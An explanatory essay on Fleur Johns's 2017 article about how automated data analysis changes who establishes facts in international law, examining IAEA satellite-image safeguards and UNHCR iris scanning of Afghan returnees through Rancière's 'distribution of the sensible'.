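# Fleur Johns's "Data, Detection, and the Redistribution of the Sensible in International Law"

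## The article's question and its use of Rancière

*Data, Detection, and the Redistribution of the Sensible in International Law* is an article by Fleur Johns, a professor of law at UNSW Sydney. It appeared in the January 2017 issue of the *American Journal of International Law* (volume 111, pages 57–103) and went online on 18 May 2017. It concerns how international institutions find out what is happening in the world, and what changes when they hand part of that work to software. Johns examines two cases. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful use, and now relies on satellite images to do so. The UN High Commissioner for Refugees (UNHCR) began comparing images of returning Afghans' eyes in 2002 to detect people who had already received aid.

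The article opens with the refugee case. In 2002 an Afghan woman, whom Johns calls Amena, goes to the Takhta Baig repatriation centre near Peshawar, in northwestern Pakistan, to ask for a small cash grant and some supplies to help her family move back to Afghanistan. A camera photographs one of her eyes, and almost at once a computer alarm sounds. Officials take her aside and later refuse her request because, according to the iris verification program, she had already received help that year. When they ask, she admits that she has applied several times, under pressure from her family.

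An international organisation has just decided what a person may have, based on a fact that perhaps only Amena knew until the alarm went off. This looks little like international law, since there is no judge and nobody mentions a treaty. Johns asks who gets to establish such facts and who can dispute them. Her abstract, posted in April 2017, describes verifying the condition of the world as part of international legal work. She argues that automating this work changes who can take part in it, how its results can be contested, and where the power to govern lies.

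### From dams to data

In an interview with her Chinese translator, Zhonghua Du (Du and Johns 2026, in *Encounters in International Law*), Johns says she trained mainly in international law and not at all in computer science. She traces her interest in the subject to a project on hydropower dams in the Mekong basin, where conflicts that might have gone to court in other countries appeared as disputes over scientific and financial models. She began to study modelling as a way of governing, then the algorithms inside the models, and eventually came to think that data flows were a better place to start than algorithms.

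An early result was a short essay, Johns (2014), in *The Turn to Data Analytics and International Law*, which begins on an aeroplane. A friend who had planned to travel with Johns paid cash for her ticket and then dropped out, and Johns ordered a special meal. Each fact is innocent, but border-control software can pool such traces, and some combinations will bring a passenger to an official's attention. Johns called this device the "list-plus-algorithm", meaning a list of people or things on which officials are expected to act, joined to a procedure that sorts data to add to the list or apply it.

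She found the same pairing in settings that have little to do with airports. When governments nominate people for the UN's sanctions list of Al-Qaida and Taliban associates, they often draw on automated analysis of openly available data. Under the treaty on trade in endangered species, proposals to list an animal or plant typically include output from models of where the species lives, and many of the scientists who run the modelling software do not understand how it works. The public can read both lists, but it is much harder to find out how a name got onto them.

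The part of the essay most useful for understanding Johns's later work is her account of why lawyers' usual remedies fit badly. Calling the airport case profiling assumes a fairly stable picture of the suspect type, but the clusters in this kind of analysis keep moving as new data arrive. Arguing that the rule catches too many people and needs tightening assumes, Johns replies, that whoever notices the line is in the wrong place can also redraw it. The software designer can redraw it but may never learn whom it hurts, while the official or passenger who sees the harm can't change the code. This seems right about how contracting for software tends to work. It is also already an argument about how abilities are spread among people, and Johns takes it up from there in the 2017 article.

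Johns returned to the pairing in 2016 in the article "Global Governance Through the Pairing of List and Algorithm". The legal scholar Gavin Sullivan contributed to a symposium on the 2017 article later that year. His *"Taking on the Technicalities" of International Law* quotes her concern in the 2016 piece with the "distributional implications of technological developments for international legal order". In 2014 she had mostly worried that lawyers could not see into the patterns. By 2017 she was treating the making of patterns as one of the ways international institutions see. She needed an account of perception that was also an account of power, and took it from the French philosopher Jacques Rancière.

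### What Rancière means by the distribution of the sensible

The "sensible" here means whatever the senses can take in, not what shows good sense. Rancière's French phrase is *le partage du sensible*, and *partage* means both sharing and dividing, a double meaning that "distribution" only partly keeps. The distribution of the sensible is the shared order that determines what people in a community can see, hear and say, and which of them can do so. The same order gives them a common world and unequal places in it.

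Rancière pairs this idea with two terms that he uses in unusual senses, "police" and "politics". In his introduction to the English edition of Rancière (2004), *The Politics of Aesthetics*, the translator Gabriel Rockhill explains that "police" means the whole arrangement that divides a community into groups, positions and functions, and so separates those who take part from those who don't. Elections and cabinets, which most of us would call politics, mostly belong to this arrangement, and uniformed officers are at most a small part of it. "Politics" interrupts the arrangement when people who have no part in it make themselves seen and heard, and so change what everyone can perceive.

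Rancière's example in "Ten Theses on Politics", which Johns also cites, is a street where the police tell passers-by to move along because there is nothing to see. The police treat the street as a space for traffic. Politics begins when people who should be passing through stop and make the street a place where a public appears, as workers or as citizens. Rancière makes a similar point about speech. For a long time, assigning workers or women to a domestic space was enough to keep them out of public life, because others expected to hear only cries of hunger or anger from there, never an argument. These groups won a hearing when others began to recognize the same sounds as speech.

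Rancière treats equality as an assumption that people test when they interrupt the order by acting as though they were already equals. Rockhill stresses that Rancière does not see equality as a distant goal that a better-designed system might reach. These interruptions are temporary, and no form of government can guarantee them.

### How Johns adapts the idea

The people Rancière describes can appear in the same physical place, such as a street. Participants in international law have no such shared place, so someone has to assemble whatever they perceive in common, using inspections, registers, photographs and reports. Johns builds her vocabulary around that work.

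Johns starts with *sensing practice*, which she defines as "the work of trying to detect and verify certain worldly phenomena" (quoted in Del Mar, *Introduction to Symposium on Fleur Johns*). Alexander (2017) points out in *Reflections on sensing practice and power* that Johns keeps sensing and knowing distinct but ties them closely together, so that a sensing practice also includes the "claims to knowledge, that are mobilized in the course of perception". In the room at Takhta Baig, the practice therefore includes both the photographs and the step from a match between two images to the statement that this woman has been here before.

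Johns also uses "sense" to mean more than eyesight. In the article's notes, she disagrees with legal theorists who hold that law privileges the visual, and she draws on feminist scholarship to reject the usual split between abstract reasoning and what bodies do. Under her broader definition, an official filling in a register and an analyst sorting the pixels of a satellite image are both sensing, so her argument covers more than machines replacing human eyes.

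Any institution has to decide who will do the perceiving, with what equipment, and whose report will count when two reports conflict. Johns calls that arrangement a *sensory economy*, and Rancière's allotment of places applies to it. At Takhta Baig the officials begin from the program's output, and Amena gives her account of the earlier applications in reply to it, so she has a place in the economy mainly as something to be sensed.

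Johns's broadest term is the *global sensorium*, the common stock of perceived facts on which international law relies. Culver, in *Sensing Possibility in International Law*, describes it as a shared set of facts that matter to how international legal institutions work. For example, two governments need some agreement about what a third has built before they can argue about what a treaty requires of it.

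In Johns's account, the sensorium is itself unequal, not a neutral pool that unequal states and people draw on. Critics often say that international law reflects or worsens inequalities of race, gender or wealth that exist outside it. Johns goes further in footnote 36, writing that "the purported commonality of the international legal field is made of inequality". On her account, the common world exists because some people's perceptions become facts for everyone, while other people mainly supply the material. She thus applies both senses of *partage* at the international level.

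Johns's use of the idea differs from Rancière's in one respect. In Rockhill's account, people without a part redistribute the sensible by claiming one. The redistribution in Johns's title can happen without such a claim, for example when an agency buys a new system and trains staff to use it. Such a change could open the field to new people or close it further, and either could happen without anyone having argued for it.

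### The two central claims

Johns summarizes her argument near the end of the article, on page 102, and Culver quotes both main claims. The first is that people who do international law and policy work must struggle to "sustain a sensory economy capable of being experienced in common", and that the discipline's authority and efficacy depend on it. The second is that the capacity to sustain such an economy and confront some of its hierarchies "may be adversely affected by growing recourse to automated data analysis".

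These two claims seem at first to conflict with footnote 36, because if the common world is made of inequality, it isn't clear why losing it should be a worry. The second claim's reference to hierarchies suggests an answer. People can challenge an unequal order of perception only if they can perceive it as an order, with someone in it whose report they might dispute. Refugees can argue with an official who says he remembers their faces, but it is much less clear how they could argue with an alarm. On this reading, Johns fears that the new arrangements will be harder to challenge than the older ones, though she doesn't defend the older ones as fair.

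The claims also need different kinds of support. The first is close to a point about what law is, since a rule that nobody can match to agreed facts does not govern much. The second is a prediction, which Johns hedges with "may", and it depends largely on how the older practices compare with the newer ones. If outsiders could never really contest the findings of inspectors and camp officials, then little is lost through automation. So the two cases have to show that the older practices gave outsiders ways to contest findings that the newer ones do not.

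Johns discusses Rancière only briefly, and she explains why in footnote 38. She complains that legal writers too often bring in a "deus ex machina drawn from another scholarly field", a theory supposedly free of law's own troubles that will lead hapless lawyers out of them. She wants to avoid giving that impression, and adds that Rancière's own work warns against treating him this way. Her reason is fair, but her brevity leaves readers to work out much of the fit between his ideas and her argument. Mallard, in *Rules and Monitoring Systems*, doubts that she needed Rancière rather than Foucault.

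### What she sets aside, and how she proceeds

Johns carefully distinguishes her question from similar ones about privacy and due process. A privacy lawyer looking at Amena's case would ask whether UNHCR had any right to photograph her eye and how long it may keep the image. A due process lawyer would ask whether she could appeal. Sullivan reports Johns's view that these debates focus on the relation between an individual and whoever holds the data, and so obscure the effects on the international legal order as a whole. Even if Amena had flawless privacy protection and a right of appeal, there would still have been a change in who establishes the facts. That seems correct, although a real right of appeal would surely give her some of the power to contest that Johns has in mind, so the questions partly overlap.

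Johns criticizes the scholarship on expertise more pointedly. Her main example is David Kennedy's *A World of Struggle* (2016), which explains global power by how experts fight one another over terms and territory and keep non-experts out. Culver quotes Johns as questioning whether experts' authority depends mostly on these practices. Takhta Baig illustrates part of her reason. The staff at such terminals operate the machines and, in words that Sullivan quotes, make "little to no claim to expertise at all", so a theory about struggles between experts does not easily apply to them.

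The article is closer to the literature on indicators, which studies the power of rankings, scores and statistics in global governance. Johns says her argument is broader. She treats counting as one sensing practice among many and, as Del Mar quotes her, holds that sensory practice helps sustain law on the global plane in general, "by propagating and repropagating inequality". She aligns herself with newer research on big data, in which software looks for patterns that nobody specified beforehand, whereas an indicator measures something its makers chose.

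Johns offers a "meso-level" redescription, which she places in footnote 35 between a detailed empirical study of particular cases and an all-explaining account of global legal order. She reads manuals, model agreements, press releases and conference papers, and describes the routines in them closely enough that a familiar institution starts to look strange. For comparison she cites Anne Orford's essay "In Praise of Description" (2012), which argues that legal scholars can usefully describe instead of explaining and criticising, or at least instead of criticising in the ways most common in their field. Johns calls her cases "two illustrative snapshots" and puts her claims forward "in a speculative or polemical mode". She also says she is working "against hopelessness and foreclosure", a phrase that Del Mar picks out.

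A snapshot can show that something happens and how, but not how often or whether it happens elsewhere, which limits how far the cases can support the second claim in particular. Johns introduces the woman in the opening scene with "Let us call her Amena", and Mallard notes that Johns acknowledges writing her own vignettes where she lacks ethnographic ones. The scene is best read as a reconstruction that lets readers watch the routine from the chair in front of the camera, rather than as one woman's testimony. Speaking of her later research in Du and Johns, Johns calls this way of working "non-positivist empiricism" and describes it as "a making, not a recording".

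## Nuclear safeguards: from inspectors to automated image analysis

Johns's nuclear case starts with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in July 1968 and came into force in March 1970. Five states kept their nuclear weapons and accepted a duty to pursue disarmament. All other members promised not to acquire any, and under Article III they must accept the IAEA's checks. Each of these states settles the details in a separate agreement with the agency.

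The template for those agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. It sets out who may look at what, and Johns bases much of her description on it.

### Accounts, seals and inspectors

Each state divides its nuclear plants into "material balance areas" and records what enters each area, what leaves and what remains. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 120 and ships out 100. Its records should show 520 kilograms. If staff then measure only 517, three are "unaccounted for". This doesn't necessarily mean theft, because weighing and sampling are imprecise, so the agency has to give the limits of accuracy along with the amount. If the margin of error is plus or minus four kilograms, measurement error alone could explain the missing three.

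Inspectors check the state's reports against its records and take their own measurements. They also put seals on containers so they can tell later if someone has opened one. On routine visits they may go only to points agreed in advance. The state usually gets a week's notice, or 24 hours where a plant handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, though some visits can be unannounced. Routine inspection of a reactor is limited to 50 days of one inspector's time per year.

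The state can also object to individual inspectors. The agency's director general sends it each proposed inspector's name, qualifications, nationality and grade, and the state has 30 days to respond. If it objects, the agency must propose someone else. Repeated refusals that hinder inspections go to the Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees the agency. Once inside a plant, inspectors may not run any equipment or give orders to the staff, and the state can send its own officials to accompany them.

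Johns concludes that this system makes a small, "specially anointed" class of experts the world's "official sensors" (quoted by Sullivan). She calls their work "ocular" because so much depends on a trained person going somewhere and looking. Inspectors also bring what she describes as "intensely human" intuitions and bodily senses (quoted by Culver). Some of this work was also public theatre, such as the 1991 stand-off between inspectors and Iraqi officials in a Baghdad car park, which Alexander highlights.

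The word "ocular" describes the inspectors' visits better than the safeguards system as a whole. The 1972 text treats accounting as the measure "of fundamental importance", with seals and surveillance as complements. It already recommends instruments, statistical techniques and random sampling. Johns discusses the seals and instruments, but inspectors used their eyes largely to check accounting records, so the agency had relied on statistics for decades before automated analysis was introduced.

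The same document shows that under the older practice only governments could contest a finding. An inspected state receives the inspection results and the agency's conclusions, and it can take questions of interpretation to the Board and most disputes to arbitration. If the Board finds that the agency can't verify the state's material, the state can't take that finding to arbitration, but the Board must give it every reasonable opportunity to offer reassurance. The agency may publish only summaries of what it learns about a state's material, and only if the Board decides to and the state agrees. Someone living next to the plant had no formal way to dispute a finding and would probably never hear of one.

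### Looking for what nobody declared

This kind of accounting covers material that a state has declared. In the early 1990s it emerged that Iraq, a party to the treaty, had been running a secret weapons programme. The IAEA's Board responded in 1997 by adopting the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that states can add to their existing safeguards agreements.

Under the protocol, a state must describe its whole fuel cycle, from uranium mines to nuclear waste (Congressional Research Service, 2017). It must also disclose related research and its manufacture and export of nuclear equipment. Inspectors can visit at short notice and take environmental samples, which can reveal traces of nuclear work. According to an IAEA booklet on the strengthened system, the aim is credible assurance about "the absence of undeclared material and activities".

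Inspectors can check a ledger against a storeroom, but it is much harder to confirm that nothing is hidden anywhere in a country, because they can't walk over all of it. Satellites can cover large areas without anyone's permission, and the notes to *Data, Detection, and the Redistribution of the Sensible in International Law* cite a pilot study of commercial satellite images for safeguards from as early as 1996. Someone then has to look at all the images, and researchers set out to automate this work.

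### How software compares two satellite images

Several of the technical papers Johns cites come from researchers at Forschungszentrum Jülich, a research centre in western Germany. An early trial by Niemeyer and Nussbaum, in *Automation of change detection procedures for nuclear safeguards-related monitoring purposes*, covered 17 nuclear-related locations in Iran. They scanned wide areas using images with pixels 15 to 30 metres across, then examined some sites in sharper images.

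The process begins with two images of the same ground from different dates, which the software lines up so that each pixel covers the same spot. It then divides the picture into objects. In the method that Listner and Niemeyer (2011), in *Object-based Change Detection*, describe, every pixel starts as its own segment. The program merges neighbouring segments if the result is uniform enough, which it tests with the condition

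h(S) < T

where h(S) measures how mixed the merged segment S would be and T is a threshold that the user sets. A low T produces many small objects and a high T produces a few large ones.

Dividing images into objects is harder when the images come from two dates. If the program divides each image separately, it may draw different outlines where nothing has changed, which makes the objects hard to match. If it uses one set of outlines for both images, it can't detect a change in an object's shape. Listner and Niemeyer apply the first image's outlines to the second, test every merge against the new data, and break up the segments that fail.

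The next step is to classify the objects. In supervised learning, an analyst labels some objects as, say, industrial areas, settlements or water, and the program looks for the features, such as colour, shape or texture, that best separate these classes. Without labels, a program can still group similar objects (unsupervised learning), but a person has to decide afterwards what each group is. Niemeyer and Nussbaum used labelled classes and a statistical procedure to choose the features.

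To find changes, it isn't enough to subtract one image from the other, since haze or a different season would alter almost every pixel. The Jülich researchers use a technique called multivariate alteration detection. It finds weighted combinations of the colour bands that correspond as closely as possible between the two dates, and only then subtracts. With N bands this gives N differences, M₁ to M_N. The program divides each by its standard deviation σ, squares it, and adds up the results:

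Z = (M₁/σ₁)² + … + (M_N/σ_N)²

For ground that hasn't changed, Z roughly follows a known distribution (chi-square with N degrees of freedom), so the program can convert a high Z into a probability that something has changed. Places with high Z values go to an analyst.

### An invented example

Suppose a desert valley contains a declared research reactor. Between two satellite passes, the government builds a hall next to the reactor and digs a tunnel entrance three kilometres away.

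To save computing time, the program, like Niemeyer and Nussbaum's, divides the image into a chessboard of squares and discards those whose brightness hardly varies, on the assumption that uniform ground is unlikely to contain small man-made structures. Each square is ten pixels by ten, and the desert has a brightness of 120. The hall fills ten pixels of its square at a brightness of 180, which gives that square a standard deviation of 18. The tunnel entrance fills four pixels of its square at 140, which gives a standard deviation of about 4. With a cut-off of 5, the program keeps the square containing the hall and discards the one containing the tunnel entrance. A cut-off of 3 would keep the tunnel entrance, but also many squares of rock and scrub.

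The program now has to classify the hall. If the builders painted the roof the colour of sand, a classifier that relies on colour may label it as soil, while one that also uses shape may detect the straight edges and label it as industrial. Suppose the hall is labelled industrial and gets a change score of 11, based on four colour bands. Unchanged ground scores above 9.5 about 5 percent of the time, and above 13.3 about 1 percent of the time. A threshold of 9.5 would therefore flag the hall, and a threshold of 13.3 would miss it. But among 20,000 unchanged objects, the lower threshold produces about 1,000 false alarms and the higher one about 200, so an office with three analysts might well prefer the higher one.

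Suppose the office accepts the false alarms anyway. An analyst sees the hall, orders a sharper image and perhaps recommends a visit, and the government can argue about what the hall is for. Nobody sees the tunnel, because months earlier someone picked a cut-off that excluded it to make the program run faster. No analyst decided to ignore the tunnel, and there is no finding about it for the government to dispute.

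In the trial, the software labelled a 2002 image of a nuclear research centre at Esfahan with about 90 percent accuracy. Accuracy was about 80 percent on an image from the following year, after a small adjustment to one feature. These figures measure how well the software applied labels such as "road" and "vegetation", not how often it would find a secret plant. It could not yet distinguish nuclear sites from other industrial ones, and Niemeyer and Nussbaum thought it overconfident to expect software to replace the analyst completely. Software has improved a great deal since then. Better software would miss fewer tunnels, but someone would still have to decide how many false alarms are worth an analyst's time.

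### Who gains influence

In a passage Sullivan quotes, Johns writes that these methods automate "even the determination of what constitutes an 'object'". The Jülich papers only partly support this. The program draws the outlines, but people choose the merging threshold, the cut-off for discarding squares and the list of classes. It seems more accurate to say that different people now make the decision, at an earlier stage.

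Del Mar notes Johns's attention to unknown people who exercise "quiet power", among them a lead researcher in Jülich's safeguards group. The 1972 agreement gives a state 30 days to turn down an inspector but has no such procedure for the people who design image software. I think this contrast is the best evidence in the nuclear case that automation redistributes influence, but it is limited because publishing a method doesn't give a researcher control over how the agency uses it.

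Redistribution also happens in the other direction. The Jülich researchers publish their formulas and test results, which makes their methods easier to criticise than an inspector's intuition. People outside governments can also obtain satellite images. The article's notes cite a 2015 newspaper story about images that showed North Korea refurbishing a nuclear facility. Johns contrasts her view with that of Chris Perkins and Martin Dodge, who stress that people can reuse such images to challenge those in power. Their view seems to have some merit for nuclear sites.

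Johns also warns that when the agency acts, the link between its action and a particular body of data "will typically not be made apparent in any public arena". This is probably true, but the 1972 confidentiality rules already had much the same effect. With automation, even the agency's own staff may be unable to say why a site never came to their attention.

Alexander doubts that analysts can stay behind the scenes for long. The agency still has to persuade others that a state is or isn't complying, so its analysts will need to learn diplomacy and media relations or work with colleagues who have those skills. She suggests that Johns's warning could encourage people inside or outside the agency to press for more openness. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, gives another reason to keep inspectors involved. In a 2004 interview that Johns cites, he argued that people on the spot may reach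 conclusions "closer to reality" than remote intelligence allows, and that the two kinds of checking should stay separate.

Finally, the public's position changes. Johns reports enthusiasm at the IAEA for combining satellite data with information from "citizen sensors", ordinary people whose posts and photographs might be revealing. Alexander points out that these people can go to prison. A government hiding nuclear work might treat them as whistleblowers, even if they did not know the agency was using their photographs. Their material is also expensive to verify, since details such as time and place are often missing or false. Citizens may therefore help detect violations without any say in how the agency uses their material, and they would bear much of the risk.

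### Mallard's longer history

Johns's account moves from inspectors to satellites. Mallard, a sociologist who has written a history of nuclear diplomacy, thinks this leaves out why the IAEA detected so little to begin with. In the 1960s the IAEA monitored particular facilities. The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints the 1965 rules for that system. Western Europe had its own agency, EURATOM, which tracked material and checked whether it was used as declared, though in France the declared use didn't have to be peaceful.

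When EURATOM states signed the non-proliferation treaty, EURATOM's safeguards had to be made compatible with the IAEA's, and the IAEA adopted a similar approach. Mallard argues that the diplomats largely ignored the purpose of EURATOM's rules, which was to let nuclear technology spread from the United States to Europe. The rules were also full of loopholes. He argues that adopting EURATOM's approach made it possible for Iran to build hidden facilities while claiming to follow its obligations.

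He also objects to looking only at what the IAEA could see. American intelligence had known since the late 1970s that Pakistan was building an enrichment site. The Carter administration was about to alert the IAEA's director when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. The United States then wanted Pakistan as an ally, and successive administrations kept quiet for more than a decade. Better image analysis at the IAEA would have made little difference while another government held the images. An agency that can buy and analyse its own images depends less on what the United States chooses to share, which is also a reason to welcome the change that worries Johns.

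Mallard sorts international regimes by two questions: whether their rules conflict with each other, and whether their monitoring supports those rules or undermines them.

| | Rules fit together | Rules conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring supports the rules | Alert cohesive regime | Clear-sighted regime complex |
| Monitoring undermines the rules | Myopic legal regime | Blinded regime complex |

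He reads Johns as implying that the Additional Protocol moved the nuclear regime from "myopic" to "alert", and finds this too hopeful. That reading is somewhat odd, given how worried Johns is about automation in the article. But he is right that adding new ways of seeing to an institution doesn't guarantee that they will work together.

In a footnote, Mallard corrects Johns on two facts. She describes the regime as controlling the flow of "weapons, or weapons-grade material". The 1972 agreement supports his objection, because it covers nuclear material in all peaceful activities, including ordinary reactor fuel. She also writes that the treaty "prioritizes 'observation'". Mallard replies that the treaty takes no position on methods of verification, because East and West disagreed too deeply to have adopted it otherwise. Her point is easier to defend about the 1972 agreement, which repeatedly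 provides for inspectors to "observe" sampling and measurement. Mallard calls these minor technical points, and neither affects Johns's argument about software.

### Images without inspectors

Developments since the article have made the appeal and the limits of remote monitoring clearer. Rutkowski, Niemeyer and Warner (2017) expected new satellite constellations to supply daily images of the whole world, and up to 70 images a day of selected areas. They were designing a semi-automated procedure to handle that many images.

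In June 2025, eight years after the article appeared, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Iran then cut back its cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors could not enter the damaged enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. The agency had to monitor those sites largely through satellite images, which can show trucks outside a tunnel, but inspectors still have to go inside to weigh the uranium. The agency estimated that Iran had held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent before the attacks, and it could no longer verify where all of it was.

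## Refugee registration: from field guides to iris scans

In her refugee case, Johns compares iris scanning with the methods in two older UNHCR manuals for field staff: *Registration Guidelines* (1994) and *Commodity Distribution* (1997), which is about handing out food and other supplies.

### Wristbands, purple dye and negotiation

UNHCR calls the registration guide a "toolbox" and lets staff choose methods that suit the camp. In every camp they have to avoid counting people twice. If the camp is calm and its leaders cooperate, teams go from hut to hut with a refugee leader and fit a numbered wristband on everyone, including babies. The staff have to wear wristbands too. Where this isn't feasible, a clerk can dip each person's left hand in gentian violet, a purple dye that takes some time to wash off. UNHCR expects this to frighten children, and suggests that staff put their own hands in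 the bucket and, if absolutely necessary, lick their fingers.

The last resort is much harsher. Staff build a fenced enclosure about 85 metres square for up to 10,000 people, announce it a day or two ahead, and close the entrance with thorn bush once everyone is inside. People then leave through guarded gates, where clerks give each person a token. Registration could be dangerous even before computers, and UNHCR warns that poor crowd control can lead to deaths.

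When staff can't count everyone, they estimate. In one of UNHCR's examples, they divide a site into 30 equal parts and count the households in three, finding 35, 27 and 53. The average is 38.3, so the whole site has about 1,150 households. They then compare the estimate with other evidence, such as the number of children under five, who usually make up 15 to 20 percent of a camp. UNHCR says this work takes "experience, prudence and good judgement", and warns staff not to rely on a single "snap shot" of who is present. If a father is absent, staff should find out why before cutting his family's ration, because he may be looking for work. Otherwise, families will hide such absences in future.

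The 1997 manual has a section on how to "live with uncertainty" about numbers. People need food before anyone has an accurate count, so the government, aid agencies, donors and ideally the refugees agree on a working figure. Early in an emergency, staff may compare refugee leaders' estimates of the size of their groups with staff estimates, then hand food in bulk to the leaders. Leaders can cheat, so UNHCR instructs staff to tell refugees directly what they are due and to provide scales for them to weigh their rations.

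Those scales are good evidence for Johns's argument. A refugee who received too little flour could use them to show it, whereas only governments could dispute a finding under the nuclear agreements. But manuals describe what headquarters wanted, and practice was often worse. The notes to *Data, Detection, and the Redistribution of the Sensible in International Law* cite research by Barbara Harrell-Bond and two colleagues, who suggest that officials often conducted counts on the assumption that refugees always lie. In a 2003 handbook, UNHCR itself described registration in Pakistan and several other countries in the 1980s as "inconsistent, at best".

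### The programme on the Afghan border

In March 2002, UNHCR began helping Afghans return home from Pakistan. Each person received $5 to $30 for transport, plus household supplies and wheat flour. Some people collected the package, came back to Pakistan and applied again, and UNHCR called them "recyclers". Staff tried to detect them by interviewing applicants, looking at family photographs and remembering faces. By October they had turned away more than 396,000 people, according to UNHCR's *Afghan "recyclers" under scrutiny of new technology* (2002).

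UNHCR started testing iris scanners at Takhta Baig on 30 September 2002. At first it scanned only people over 16, then everyone over 12, and from July 2003 children as young as six. UNHCR's *Afghanistan* explains that the age limit was lowered to six after staff noticed that some children looked familiar and suspected that adults were taking them through the centres repeatedly. Detection therefore still relied partly on officials' memories. Refugees had to be scanned to get the package, with exemptions only for the very young and people with physical impediments. The civil liberties group Statewatch objected to this as compulsory surveillance in *UNHCR imposing compulsory iris scans on returning refugees over six years old*.

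By October 2003 the programme had checked about 202,000 people and found about 1,000 repeat applicants, according to UNHCR's *Iris testing of returning Afghans passes 200,000 mark* (2003). UNHCR said the equipment had "performed flawlessly" in the heat and dust. To protect privacy, the system stored each person's iris code without a name, age, destination or any other personal detail.

Officials were relieved to have the machines. One official, Rifaat Tajik, told UNHCR that recognising faces had been very hard, that refugees complained of unfair treatment, and that "you could really doubt your own judgement". She expected this to change: "How can they argue now, the machine can't make a mistake." This may be the most revealing remark in the case for Johns's purposes, because Tajik welcomes the scanner partly because it will stop people from arguing.

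### How the software matches two eyes

A camera photographs the iris in near-infrared light, and software turns its texture into a string of 2,048 ones and zeros. To compare two eyes, the program counts the positions where their codes differ and divides by the number of positions compared. The result is called the Hamming distance:

HD = differing bits / bits compared

For example, the short codes 10110010 and 10010011 differ in two places out of eight, so their distance is 0.25. Codes from two unrelated eyes differ in about half their positions, and most such pairs score between 0.4 and 0.6, according to IMA's *Statistically Secure Identities*. Two photographs of the same eye give a much lower score, but rarely zero, because eyelids and reflections cover different parts each time. Someone therefore has to set a threshold below which a score counts as a match. If the threshold is too low,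 the program misses repeat applicants, and if it is too high, the program stops people who have never applied before.

A match shows only that the system has scanned this eye before, not that the person received anything. Johns nevertheless writes that the program's output showed Amena had already received help that year. Someone whom staff had scanned and cleared, but whose truck never left, would set off the same alarm as someone who had collected the package twice.

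UNHCR's report on the trial contains a real case much like Amena's. On the second day, staff turned away a woman who admitted that her husband had forced her to go through the process eight times. The machine gave the officials a reason to question her, but the database was only two days old and could have recorded at most her visits on Monday and Tuesday. The officials learned of the other visits from her own account.

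### How likely was a false match?

Suppose there is a one in a million chance that the codes of two different eyes match by accident. A woman who has never applied before sits down at the camera, and the program compares her code with 200,000 others. The chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^200,000 ≈ 0.18

or about 18 percent. This only illustrates how small risks add up in a large database. The one in a million is an assumption, not UNHCR's error rate.

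UNHCR's figures show that the true error rate was much lower. If the program compared each applicant with everyone scanned earlier, as UNHCR said, it had made about 20 billion comparisons by October 2003. At one error in a million, it would have wrongly stopped around 19,000 people, but it stopped only about 1,000. Even if all of those alarms were false, the rate was only about one in 20 million.

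The risk of a false match may have been far lower still. John Daugman, a Cambridge computer scientist whose work Johns cites, invented the standard method of iris recognition. In *Why False Match Probability does not Accumulate in Large Database Searches*, he explains that his software tightens the threshold as the database grows, which keeps the overall risk small. In *Results from 200 billion iris cross-comparisons*, he used images from border crossings in the United Arab Emirates and found a false match rate below one in 200 billion at reasonable thresholds. If UNHCR's system did as well, there was only about a one in ten chance of any false match in the programme's first year, so Tajik may have been nearly right about the machine.

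In its announcements, however, UNHCR gave neither a threshold nor an error rate. In a 2015 article, the political scientist Katja Lindskov Jacobsen criticised the agency for not disclosing the risk of false matches and for having no measures to detect and correct them. Storing the codes anonymously made false matches harder to detect and correct. Jacobsen and Steinacker (2021) point out in *Contingency Planning in the Digital Age* that a refugee could not prove that the matching code belonged to someone else, and that staff could not override the machine.

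This criticism holds even if false matches were extremely rare. UNHCR could hardly know that the system was flawless when it had no reliable way to recognise a mistake. The case also supports Johns's view that debates about privacy miss something, because UNHCR protected refugees' privacy by removing the information they would have needed to dispute a match. It could have partly avoided this problem by showing staff the date and place of the earlier scan, without a name. A man who had spent that day in hospital could then have used that fact to dispute the match.

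### Six transformations

Johns identifies six ways in which automation changed UNHCR's sensory economy. In *The Right to Dignity of Refugees*, Elspeth Guild, a scholar of refugee law, restates them and adds what she thinks refugees lose through each.

| What changes | What is lost, according to Guild |
|---|---|
| The refugee's body becomes a place to collect data | A commitment to refugees' participation |
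| Machines come between refugees and officials | Touch |
| Fixed categories based on data replace murky group relations | Judgments about refugees as groups that can act together |
| Dealings with refugees become transactions about data | Negotiation |
| Officials learn about a person in one brief moment of data collection | Good sense, prior knowledge and fuller relationships |
| The technology's uncertainties disappear from view | An awareness of uncertainty |

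The losses of negotiation and uncertainty seem the best supported. UNHCR wrote in 1997 that everyone would have to live with doubtful numbers, but by 2003 it was calling a new system flawless. An early computer check for duplicates in the 1994 guide makes the change easier to see. Staff could use it to find families whose records were about 75 percent alike and then talk to those families together, whereas a match at Takhta Baig more or less ended the discussion.

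The change in how officials treat refugees' bodies is less clear. Wristbands and purple dye had already turned bodies into records, and enclosures gave refugees little chance to participate. But some reciprocity did disappear. Staff had worn the same wristbands as the refugees and put their own hands in the dye, while nothing in UNHCR's reports suggests that officials sat in front of the camera.

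Guild also says that agencies can mine the data they collect for associations that the refugee knows nothing about. This doesn't fit the Afghan programme well, since its codes had no personal details attached and left very little to mine. The programme only checked whether an iris had been scanned before and didn't look for patterns that nobody had specified, which makes it a rather odd example of the big data methods that interest Johns.

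The comparison is also flawed because the manuals are mostly about registering and feeding whole camps, while the scanners checked claims to a one-time travel package. UNHCR introduced the scanners alongside interviews and family photographs, and it still ran registration exercises elsewhere. The scanners' closest predecessor was an official trying to remember faces, and it isn't obvious that refugees were better off disputing an official's memory than a scan result.

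### Dignity and discretion

Guild's own argument starts from human dignity. She holds that people realise their dignity in law through legal personality, the ability to hold and claim rights. When governments talk about "mass migration", they stop seeing individuals with their own reasons for leaving. Biometric systems make this worse, because officials come to trust the data more than the person, who then has no chance to offer a different account. Guild calls the result "a catastrophic dehumanization" and argues that it weakens the authority of human rights law.

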